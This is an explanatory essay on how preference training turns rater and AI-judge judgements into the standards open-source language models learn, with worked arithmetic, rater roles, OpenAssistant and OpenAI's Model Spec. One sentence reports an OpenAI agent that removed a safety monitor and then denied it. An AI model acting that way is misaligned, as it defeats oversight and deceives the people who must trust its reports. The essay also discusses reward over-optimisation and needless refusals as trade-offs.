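# Whose standards open-source language models learn from feedback, and who chooses them

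## How feedback becomes a training target

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the words that could come next in a text. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of writing, and at that stage it can only continue the text it receives. They then turn it into an assistant that answers questions by training it on judgements about which answers are better. Every such judgement rests on some idea of what makes an answer better, called the target standard. The standard might favour answers that are longer or shorter, blunt or tactful, neutral about religion or not. Developers sometimes write it down, but often it is only implicit in the pattern of judgements.

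Anyone can download and adapt an open-source language model. Many people build on the same few, so a standard that one group chose can end up in products that quite different people make and use. Those who build and study these models disagree about who should choose the standard. Candidates include the developer, the people who judge the answers, a stronger AI model, a political community and whoever deploys the model. Some would rather reduce the problem by rewarding only what a machine can check. To follow the dispute, one has to know how a judgement changes a model, and the core of that is simple arithmetic.

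### From predicting text to comparing answers

A base model has only learned to predict text, and it has picked up both good and bad habits. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A useful assistant should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers. Developers use post-training, which means all training after the base model, to favour some of the model's possible behaviours over others. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the main methods.

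Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Developers collect prompts (the texts that users type) with example answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. When OpenAI trained models in 2020 to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit, it used the posters' own short "TL;DR" summaries as examples. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* says this was not enough because a model that imitates people also imitates their poor summaries.

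The fine-tuned model writes two answers to one prompt, and a rater, who may be a paid worker or a volunteer, marks the better one. The two answers and the rater's choice form a preference pair. Much of the method's appeal is that picking the better of two summaries is much easier than writing an excellent one. Lambert cautions in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown with it. The model can learn from a pair even when both answers are wrong. Raters often record how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-step scale, but developers have commonly reduced this to a win or loss before training.

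### The reward and the penalty

Having a person judge every answer that a model produces during training would take far too long, so developers train a second model to predict the judgements. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward. Often it is a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single score. To fit it, developers need a rule that links rewards to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r$, it gives

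$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

If two answers to a prompt have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding five to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. The reward therefore doesn't measure whether an answer is good in any absolute sense.

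In the next step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model has learned from a limited set of comparisons, so its scores become unreliable if this training pushes the language model towards text unlike anything in that set. OpenAI optimised its summarisers to different degrees, asked raters to judge the results, and found that beyond a certain point more optimisation made the summaries worse. For a post by a 28-year-old who wondered whether it was too late to take up gymnastics, one heavily optimised summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

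Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \lambda \,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the fine-tuned model from which it began. The first term is the average reward of the answers that $\pi$ writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far its probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\lambda$ is a number that the developer picks: the larger it is, the closer the model stays to its start. This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues (who write the penalty as $\beta$) take as the basis of their own method:

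$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

At the optimum, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\lambda)$. Real training only approximates this.

### One reply to a grieving user

Suppose a user writes that their mother has died. The fine-tuned model gives a secular reply 90% of the time, about leaning on friends and allowing oneself time, and a religious reply 10% of the time, about prayer and the hope of reunion. For simplicity, assume all replies of one kind have the same reward. The developer shows raters pairs with one reply of each kind, and 88% of raters prefer the religious one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward for a religious reply is therefore higher by $\ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99$.

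With $\lambda = 1$, the religious reply gets a weight of $0.10 \times e^{1.99} = 0.73$, against 0.90 for the secular reply. Its share of the total is about 45%. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the exponent doubles, which raises the weight to $0.10 \times e^{3.98} = 5.4$ and the share to about 86%.

The raters are the same in both runs and nobody has changed their mind. A developer changed one setting, and the religious reply went from a minority of answers to the normal one. At $\lambda = 2$ it would have reached only 23%. Nor does the procedure have any tendency to reproduce the raters' own split: the model arrives at 88% only if $\lambda$ happens to be about 0.48. A much thinner majority can go just as far, too. If 60% of raters prefer the religious reply, the gap is only 0.41, yet $\lambda = 0.1$ again takes it to about 86%. (Whether one reward can serve both groups of raters at all is a dispute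 of its own.)

The two-reply case also shows where the solution comes from. Let $p$ be the probability of the religious reply and $p_0$ its starting value. Moving a little more probability towards that reply gains reward in proportion to the gap, and adds to the penalty in proportion to how far the log-odds have already moved. The best model lies where gain and cost balance:

$$\text{reward gap} = \lambda \left[ \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \right]$$

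Put in a gap of 1.99, $p_0 = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, and $p$ comes out at 0.45.

Developers usually choose $\lambda$ for technical reasons. Rafailov and colleagues mention keeping the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and preventing it from collapsing into a single high-scoring answer. Even if a developer tunes the penalty with only those aims in mind, the choice also determines how often the model mentions prayer to bereaved people.

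### Other routes from judgement to model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not need a separate reward model. The solution above gives the best model for a given reward. Rafailov and colleagues reversed it to find the reward for which a given model would be best. That reward is $\lambda \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{start}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between rewards, so the extra term cancels, leaving a formula for the raters' choices that depends only on the model in training, its starting point and $\lambda$. Developers can then train on the pairs directly. Each step makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. An ideal DPO run on the grief example ends at the same 45% or 86%, because the formula still includes $\lambda$. DPO is simpler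 than reinforcement learning and needs less computation. It can also use pairs that somebody else has already collected, but a small open project that does this adopts the judgements of raters it had no contact with. All these methods, with or without a reward model, are called preference training.

In AI feedback, a language model replaces the human rater. The developer gives this judge model a prompt, two answers and some instructions, and its choices become preference pairs, which are used in training as before. The instructions may take the form of a charter, a written list of principles against which the judge compares the answers. Anthropic calls its list a constitution and its method Constitutional AI. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical study of what raters are for, notes that early comparisons found AI feedback about as good as human feedback or better,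 and much cheaper. But the judge model must still interpret the charter, and Coyne points out that it relies on its own training text to decide whether an answer counts as "harmful".

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or runs tests on a piece of code. Some instructions can be checked the same way. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A program can check the letters but not whether the poem is good. Rubrics, which Lambert also covers, extend the idea to work without a single right answer by breaking quality into specific criteria for a judge to mark. No automatic check exists for the reply to the grieving user, and whoever wrote a rubric for it would first have to decide whether prayer belongs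 in it.

### Where a standard enters

Since the same raters can produce a model that gives the religious reply 45% or 86% of the time, their standard cannot be the only one at work. Somebody's idea of a better answer can get in at each of these points:

- The written objective. OpenAI's summarisation researchers wanted summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", in words that Coyne quotes.
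- The prompts, which fix the topics that training covers. If no prompt mentions a death, no rater gets to express a view on how to console anyone.
- The candidate answers. Had both replies in every pair been secular, nobody could have voted for prayer.
- The raters, or the judge model that replaces them. OpenAI found that its raters tended to like longer summaries, and its models drifted to the greatest length allowed. With length held constant, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the larger model's summary to the human one fell from 70% to 65%.
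- The instructions. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) records a case where the company had asked raters of summaries only to make sure of accuracy. The raters favoured sentences lifted whole from the source, and the models learned to copy.
- Aggregation, meaning how a developer combines several raters' marks. Suppose 25 people judge each grief pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice. The religious reply then wins practically every time, the 12% disappear from the data, and the fitted reward gap grows far beyond 1.99.
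- The starting model. If it had given the religious reply 1% of the time instead of 10%, the same raters at $\lambda = 1$ would have raised it only to 7%. A reply with no probability at the start can never gain any.
- The penalty $\lambda$.

Different people usually control different parts of this process. The developer sets the objective, the instructions, the aggregation and the penalty. A contractor may supply the raters, and in open projects the starting model often comes from another organisation. Inviting anyone to rate answers opens only one of these parts to the public, or perhaps three if volunteers can also write prompts and replies.

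OpenAI said its technique was "not a method for determining what the desired model behavior should be". It considered its researchers' judgement a reasonable standard for summaries. For tasks on which people disagree, it recommended that members of the affected groups help define good behaviour and work as raters.

### What raters are for

That recommendation would give raters a different job from the one they had in the summarisation project. For that project, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, explained its own definition of quality to them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. Coyne distinguishes three roles a rater can have and argues that developers seldom make clear which they intend.

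In the role of extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time for. A designer who thinks a rater got an answer wrong is free to overrule it. In the role of evidence, raters know something the designers do not, such as whether a dose of medicine is right or what their community finds offensive, so a designer who ignores them loses information. In the role of authority, the raters' choice counts because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", whose decisions give the developer a reason to act even when the developer thinks them mistaken.

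The role determines how a project should run its rating, and the recommendations conflict:

| Role of the raters | Whom to select | How to check their work | How to combine their marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' own labels, or with other raters | One winning label is usually enough; disagreement is noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with knowledge of the subject | Compare raters with one another | One winning label is usually enough |
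| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Agreement is no test of quality | Keep the share who held each view |
| Authority | A random and representative sample | Agreement is no test of quality | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a common default |

The Bradley–Terry formula treats the 12% of raters who preferred the secular reply the same way whatever role the raters have. If the raters' job is to extend the judgement of a developer who favours religious consolation, the 12% made errors, and the developer may drop them from the pool. If the raters' preferences are evidence of what a community wants, the 12% is part of the finding, and deleting it falsifies the result. If the raters have the authority to decide, the minority has been outvoted, and we have to ask what a fair procedure owes them.

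Projects often mix the roles, and Coyne thinks some mixtures are self-defeating. A company cannot treat raters as representatives of the public and also remove those who disagree with the company. Extension and evidence also conflict, unless the designers' own aim is to track the facts or the community's view. Evidence and authority can be compatible. For example, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because it is likely to be right and because the court drew the jurors at random.

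Actual pipelines do not fit these categories neatly. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose labelling instructions passed on the researchers' own preferences, is mostly a case of extension. In work from 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them for agreement, an approach Coyne classes as evidence. But they also ran a chat channel for hard cases, through which the designers' views could influence the judgements. This may have been unavoidable in practice. Coyne is more worried by developers who advertise their raters as independent experts or representatives of the public while keeping control themselves, because part of the blame for a harmful answer then appears to shift to people who had little say.

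Authority is the hardest role for raters to fill. According to Coyne, a single rater has no authority. A group has it only if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer agrees to follow the group's decisions, which developers rarely do explicitly. Taking part does not by itself give a contractor's workforce or a crowd of volunteers this authority.

Coyne recommends dividing the work by type of question. Designers may decide matters of style, such as whether the tone is excited or neutral, because the model and the reputation at stake are theirs. Knowledgeable raters should judge medication doses, a sample of the community should supply evidence on offensiveness, and raters with authority should decide whether a model takes a stance on a disputed election. This requires several rating pipelines instead of one, and somebody must still decide how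 much each counts. Coyne concedes this but replies that any single reward already contains such a weighting, though a hidden one. The reply is fair but leaves open who should set the weights.

The scheme also doesn't resolve cases like the grief example. When reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, Coyne rules out evidence but allows both extension and authority. Democratic legitimacy then favors letting the public choose, while property rights and clear responsibility favor letting the developer choose. Most of the dispute over who should choose is about such cases.

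### Open weights and open recipes

How much of this an outsider can trace depends on what the developer releases. People commonly use "open-source" for two kinds of model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers set by training, but the developer may withhold other things. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and recipe. Lambert therefore lists open weights and open data separately when comparing models.

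Someone who has only the weights can give the model the grief prompt a thousand times, count the religious replies, and train the model further until the count changes. They can't tell from the count how the model was originally trained. A 45% share is consistent with a pool in which 88% of raters preferred the religious reply and the developer set $\lambda = 1$. It is equally consistent with a pool in which 73% preferred it and $\lambda$ was 0.5, or with a model trained only to imitate examples, 45% of which were religious. Someone who has the whole recipe can read the pairs and the instructions, change the penalty and run the training again.

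Human judgements are the part of a training recipe that outsiders are least likely to get. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent human datasets released for models are the chipmaker NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. One obstacle is cost, since a contract of about $500,000 with a data vendor counts as small. Another is that vendors' default terms often forbid buyers to publish the data. Many new teams therefore skip human data and rely on AI feedback or on a reward model that someone else has trained. They can publish every preference pair they used, but a reader who wants to know whose standards the pairs reflect must also find out how the judge model acquired its standards.

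## Developers should write the standard

Most target standards now in use came from the companies that trained the models. The case for keeping it that way begins with conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness. When someone asks an assistant for help with something that could hurt a third person, no answer is both fully helpful and fully harmless. If raters each settle such cases in their own way, the reward model learns a mix of their judgments that nobody chose and nobody is responsible for. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) say that those who deploy an AI must take responsibility for how they define alignment (roughly, a model behaving as people want it to) and for how far the model achieves it.

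Raters also need instructions, whoever they are. Even when Anthropic's crowdworkers interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, the researchers set part of the standard. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how the researchers had already separated helpfulness from harm by dividing the work into two tasks. In one, workers picked the more helpful and honest of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery. A developer that makes such choices anyway might as well put them in writing.

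People can also inspect a written rule and ask for its correction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes this argument for the Model Spec, the company's public rulebook for its models. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have nothing definite to debate, and the model would decide what to refuse. OpenAI argues that greater intelligence wouldn't solve this, because it doesn't settle how a model should trade one value against another. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the business ethically. A reader who disagrees can point to the line they think is wrong. Readers can do the same with a charter from outside industry, such as the Swiss AI Charter, which a public research initiative wrote for its own model. The argument therefore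 supports written rules more than it supports having companies write them.

### Helpful, honest, harmless

The standard that most developers have followed consists of three words. Askell and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, defined an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless:

- A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for details it needs and redirects ill-informed requests.
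- An honest one gives accurate information and doesn't overstate its own abilities. It is also calibrated, so that of the claims it makes with 80% confidence, 80% are correct.
- A harmless one does not offend or discriminate, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care with advice on which a lot depends.

Askell and colleagues chose these criteria because they were "simple and memorable" and seemed to cover most of what people want from an AI. They warned that the three conflict, that all are at least somewhat subjective, and that ideas of harm vary across people and cultures. These criteria don't determine how a model should reply to the grieving user from the previous section. A mention of prayer may console one mourner and offend another, and whether it is honest to offer hope of a reunion depends on one's religion.

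Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same three criteria for InstructGPT, the assistant that OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3. They wrote that it had learned the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the raters and the researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". OpenAI had hired 40 contractors as raters. According to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what developers disclose about this work, 53% of the raters were based in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, three quarters were under 35, and OpenAI had screened candidates partly for agreement with its researchers. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website, so their interests largely determined which topics the raters saw.

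The raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. New raters, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had learned more than the quirks of 40 people. Ouyang and colleagues did not establish how it would do with broader groups of users, or on prompts where people disagree about the right behaviour.

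OpenAI wrote its criteria down, but their order of priority still changed. According to Chalkidis, OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness to the user first when they judged answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The researchers also measured honesty by whether a model's statements were true, because they could not tell what it believes.

### From a written priority to a reward

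A priority such as "safety first" affects training only once someone turns it into numbers. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open-weight model of the same name, describes several steps in that process. Meta asked the people who wrote example answers to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness when a prompt could lead to a problematic reply. For preference training, it collected about 1.4 million comparisons, with separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and trained a separate reward model for each.

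A developer can write its own guidelines and still train its models on judgements that other people made under different ones. Meta trained its helpfulness reward model on all its own helpfulness comparisons, combined with equal parts of data sampled from its safety comparisons and from open-source datasets. It trained its safety reward model on all its own safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data, with helpfulness data making up the remaining 10%. Meta's standard of safety therefore came partly from Anthropic's crowdworkers, who were all in the United States and had worked without a strict definition of harm.

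Meta's raters also recorded how much better the chosen answer was, on a four-level scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta trained the reward model to score the two answers further apart when raters had recorded a bigger difference, so a strong preference changed the model more than a weak one.

With two reward models, every answer has two scores, and reinforcement learning needs one. An invented case shows how much depends on the rule that combines them. A user asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. One answer names them and adds a warning, and the other refuses:

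| | Helpfulness score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Names the products and warns | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Refuses | 0.20 | 0.95 |

If the developer takes a weighted average with equal weights, the informative answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.575. If safety counts four times as much as helpfulness, the refusal scores higher, 0.80 to 0.66. The two tie when safety counts twice as much.

Now suppose the developer uses a cut-off instead: an answer below a minimum safety score gets zero, and any other answer gets its helpfulness score. With the minimum at 0.5, the informative answer wins easily. At 0.7 it gets zero and the refusal wins. Both the average and the cut-off could be honest readings of "safety first", but only under the average can enough helpfulness make up for a low safety score. Charters are rarely worded precisely enough to show which rule is meant, so an engineer who picks the rule and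 its number is deciding part of the standard.

Meta made a similar decision for Llama 3 when it set the proportions of its training examples. Chalkidis reports that Meta ran experiments to find the best ratio of adversarial, borderline and helpfulness examples, trading needless refusals against breaches of its safety policy. The best ratio depends on how many needless refusals a developer will accept to avoid one breach.

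### What six model families disclose

Chalkidis examined three years of public documents on six model families, three of them closed (GPT, Claude and Gemini) and three open-weight (Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen). The survey put ten questions to each family:

1. What are the objectives?
2. Who decided on them?
3. Which objective comes first in a conflict?
4. How did raters give their judgements?
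5. How did the developer hire, select and prepare the raters?
6. Where did the prompts come from?
7. Did the developer filter the judgements?
8. How many judgements did it collect?
9. How did it use them in training?
10. Did it publish them?

All six families pursue some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, and Chalkidis found that no developer had seriously contested or altered the three. The answers on authority, conflicts and publication were thinner:

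| Family | Who decided | How conflicts are ranked | Preference data published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | OpenAI's researchers, on the company's behalf | Helpfulness first in InstructGPT's training, truthfulness and harmlessness first in its evaluation; nothing later | None |
| Claude | Anthropic's developers, following Askell and colleagues | No rule for raters; developers reweighted the two kinds of data afterwards | About 160,000 pairs, from 2022 |
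| Gemini | Unclear; Google names internal councils, but for review | A "particular focus on safety", with no method given | None |
| Llama | Not stated | Harmlessness first for some of Llama 2's example answers; tuned by experiment for Llama 3 | None |
| Gemma | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Qwen | Not stated | Not stated | None |

The only three families whose weights anyone can download are also the three whose documents don't say who decided. Releasing weights evidently puts little pressure on a developer to explain its standard. The documents have also become less informative over time. Most of what Chalkidis learned came from reports from 2022 and 2023, while later reports concentrate on benchmark results and new abilities. Chalkidis doesn't rule out commercial secrecy but thinks the main reasons are that developers turned to reasoning and other new abilities, may have had nothing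 new to report about human feedback, and relied increasingly on AI feedback and verifiable rewards.

A survey of documents can show only what companies disclosed. Meta may well have had a careful procedure for choosing Llama's objectives that it never described. The survey also leaves out DeepSeek, Mistral and the fully open OLMo models, so its findings don't extend to open-source development as a whole. Its list of documents for the GPT family omits OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, which deals at length with conflicts.

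### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Spec ranks instructions by their source, in what OpenAI calls a chain of command. A few hard rules come first, such as the one against helping someone make a bomb, and neither users nor the companies that build on the model can override them. Most other rules are defaults. By default the model should not be abusive, for instance, but a user who asks for a comic roasting should generally get one. Some defaults, such as truthfulness and objectivity, change only with an explicit instruction, while tone and style can also adapt to hints in the conversation.

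Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change, dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and a group from several departments approves the final version. OpenAI says staff often reach consensus once they have written the tradeoffs down precisely. This is some support for written standards, though everyone in the discussion works for the same company.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need judgement for situations their instructions do not cover. Under three of the values, the model should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, and be truthful and open, which is close to helpful, harmless and honest. Under the other two, it should act with care and support people's ability to choose for themselves. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI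 Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and judged the two similar in substance. He complained that although the five values often conflict, many of the new examples have answers that several rules support, so they don't show what OpenAI wants when the rules conflict. If the chief reason to let a company write the standard is that somebody must settle conflicts, the examples in which rules conflict matter most.

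OpenAI has also released open-weight models, called gpt-oss, over which its *Model Spec* (2025) has less authority. The Spec says that it covers the models that power OpenAI's products, including those that other firms reach through its programming interface. It is not clear that this includes a copy of gpt-oss on somebody else's computer. The download includes whatever behaviour OpenAI trained into the weights, but the person who runs the copy takes the top place in the chain of command. They can write the standing instructions and train the model further, so they can undo even a hard rule. The download does not include OpenAI's monitoring and enforcement of its usage policies, which the company treats as separate layers of safety.

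In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, Chan suggests that developers who adapt a model might publish their own specs. These could be more useful than the original developer's spec because, for example, a firm that builds a legal assistant knows more about which legal questions need care.

### Service goals and human values

In a footnote, Chalkidis complains that writers on alignment often use the word "value" to pass off narrow service goals as universal human values. This criticism of how goals are presented fits only some of the companies. Most of the surveyed documents contain no such claim, and Ouyang and colleagues expressly rejected it. But Askell and colleagues introduced their three criteria as the meaning of "aligned with human values", and Alibaba wrote that post-training keeps Qwen 2's answers "in harmony with human values".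 Anthropic at least offers a reason, since its constitution for the Claude models draws partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

The claim that the goals are service goals has better support. When InstructGPT's raters judged harmlessness, they checked, among other things, whether an answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Chalkidis also cites Obi and colleagues (2024), who found that preference datasets mostly reflect the value of getting information, and much less often well-being or civic life. OpenAI's Spec names three goals, the third of which is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI does not want its models to pursue these goals directly, and it promises to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue. But it also says the goals should help resolve ambiguities in the rules, so the company's legal and reputational risk can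 influence cases the rules leave open.

Defenders can reply that OpenAI published that goal, and that publishing the rules lets people contest them. Mowshowitz, for example, noticed that the October revision dropped or reduced passages on loving humanity and being curious as part of retiring OpenAI's "style guidance", and he objected that love of humanity is not a matter of style. Nobody could have made that criticism of an unpublished rater manual. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI is asking the public where it disagrees with the new balance, and that the company says earlier feedback led to many changes.

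Publishing a spec is less useful if the model doesn't follow it. Chan points out that a developer could answer public criticism by editing its spec without changing the model. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin notes that a week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Chan wants developers to report regularly how well their models follow each rule. OpenAI has released a set of tests meant to cover as much of the Spec as possible, and says that newer models do better on them. Chan also warns that a company that must report good scores has a motive to write vaguer rules or leave out the difficult ones.

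By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model and test it as often as they like, and the developer can't alter that copy in the meantime. But outsiders often lack a written standard to test it against. This may be changing. Chan counted only two companies with published specs, OpenAI and Anthropic, but Microsoft published one in September 2026. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun to publish specs, with little independent guidance on how to write them. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that companies that sign the code must describe a model's principles, how it ranks instructions, and what it should refuse. They must give this description to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator may be able to challenge rules that the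 public never sees.

A company can still change a rule it has published, even if its model follows that rule faithfully. Outsiders may persuade OpenAI, but its own staff approve the text. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers wrote that the choice of objectives "should not be the provenance of researchers only" and raised the possibility of an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise. Chalkidis found no such body choosing the objectives of any of the six families.

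## Raters and volunteers should supply the standard

Even without an independent body to set the objectives, a developer can leave more of the standard to the people who judge the answers. One argument for this is that people often recognise a good answer without being able to explain why it is good. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, whose pace and plot no automatic check can verify. Anthropic's researchers had argued in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that human feedback has its greatest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to formalise.

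The other argument is that when many people take part, the result reflects the developer's own standards less. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a research survey, replacing contributors with an AI judge moves important decisions to that judge and whoever writes its prompt.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) add that varied raters make a model more reliable as well as fairer. What people notice depends partly on their position in society, and comparing viewpoints exposes assumptions that people with only one viewpoint would miss. They give the example of primate research, where explanations of social hierarchy stressed males until more women entered the field and noticed the active role of females. Raters with similar backgrounds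 could leave similar gaps in a model.

The three want balance to come from the mix of raters rather than from each rater trying to be neutral. A developer could ask some raters to judge as liberals and others as conservatives. They would also have a varied panel write the raters' guidelines, with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an outer limit to exclude racist and sexist values. They concede that somebody must still decide who sits on the panel and which views are legitimate.

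Whether a mix of partisan raters produces balanced answers depends on how the developer combines their ratings. Suppose a question about taxes has a left-wing, a right-wing and a balanced answer. Half the raters rank them left, balanced, right, and the other half rank them in reverse. Each answer beats each of the others half the time, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives all three the same reward, and training doesn't favour the balanced one. If 60% of the raters lean left, the left-wing answer gets the highest reward. Now suppose raters score the answers instead, giving 100 points to their own side's answer, 70 to the balanced one and 0 to the other side's. With the same 60% majority, the balanced answer averages 70 points, the left-wing answer 60 and the right-wing answer 40. The philosophers do ask developers to rethink how they combine feedback, and their advice on recruiting partisans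 works only if developers do so.

### OpenAssistant

In 2022 the German non-profit LAION started OpenAssistant, a project in which volunteers wrote and judged the training data for an open assistant. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) explain that a few laboratories held nearly all large collections of human feedback, which kept most other researchers out of this kind of work.

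The project's website split the work into small tasks. A volunteer could write an opening prompt, reply as the assistant, continue the conversation as the user, label a message for qualities such as politeness and humour, or drag competing replies into order of preference. The messages formed trees, since a prompt could have several replies and each reply could have its own continuation. So many people wanted to write prompts that the site used a lottery to choose which prompts to continue. Volunteers earned points for their work, with extra points if others ranked their replies highly. Moderators had a "Trollboard" that listed the users with the most complaints against them.

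More than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks. The dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Of its 66,497 conversation trees, 10,968 are complete and 52,159 consist of a single prompt still waiting to be selected by lottery.

The guidelines required volunteers to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first when ranking replies, and to disregard their personal beliefs and the length of a reply. Volunteers were to rank a reply that admitted ignorance above a false one and below a correct one. The assistant was supposed to be friendly and concise and to warn users about risky topics such as medicine. If someone asked for its opinion, it was supposed to present at least two common viewpoints without adopting any of them. A devout volunteer who followed these rules could not put the religious reply to the grieving user first just because they shared its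 faith.

The organisers had therefore written much of the target standard, and the volunteers applied it, which in Coyne's terms is mostly extension. But anyone could rate each guideline in a survey or propose a change through the project's public code repository, which is more than most paid raters can do.

The project then merged the rankings, normally three for each set of replies, using a voting method called ranked pairs. Suppose two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. All three prefer both A and B to C, and two prefer A to B, so the merged order is A, B, C. A reward model trained on that order does not learn that the third volunteer preferred B to A.

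Anyone could join the project, but its volunteers were not a cross-section of any public. The project announced a survey of contributors on its Discord chat server, and 270 people answered, about 2% of the volunteers and probably among the more active. Of these, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. About 41% had never contributed to a community project before, and over 95% were glad they had taken part. English and Spanish dominate the data, Spanish because well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning had publicised the project. A small number of enthusiasts also wrote a large share of the messages.

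The project released several models it had trained. Those trained to imitate the volunteers' replies mostly did somewhat better on standard tests than the base models. Preference training on the rankings had mixed results. It raised the score of a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters from 979 to 1,068 in a contest judged by AI, but lowered it from 0.20 to 0.15 on a programming test. Köpf and colleagues suspected that the results were mixed partly because volunteers had ranked replies written by people, while the reward model had to score replies written by a model. If so, the volunteers influenced these models more through what they wrote than through what they preferred. For one Falcon model, the volunteers' replies made up only about a third of the training examples. The rest came from other datasets, including one whose replies a language model had written.

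The project advised people to use its models only for academic research. Its data remained free for anyone to use, including companies, but is now dated. Wang and colleagues place it, along with Anthropic's 2022 data, in a first generation of preference datasets with simple prompts and limited quality control. They also note that it was the only multilingual dataset of its kind before their own.

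### Few instructions or many

Anthropic gave its crowdworkers far less guidance than OpenAssistant gave its volunteers. It let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, though it did tell them that "lying isn't helpful". Their data, known as HH-RLHF, contains about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

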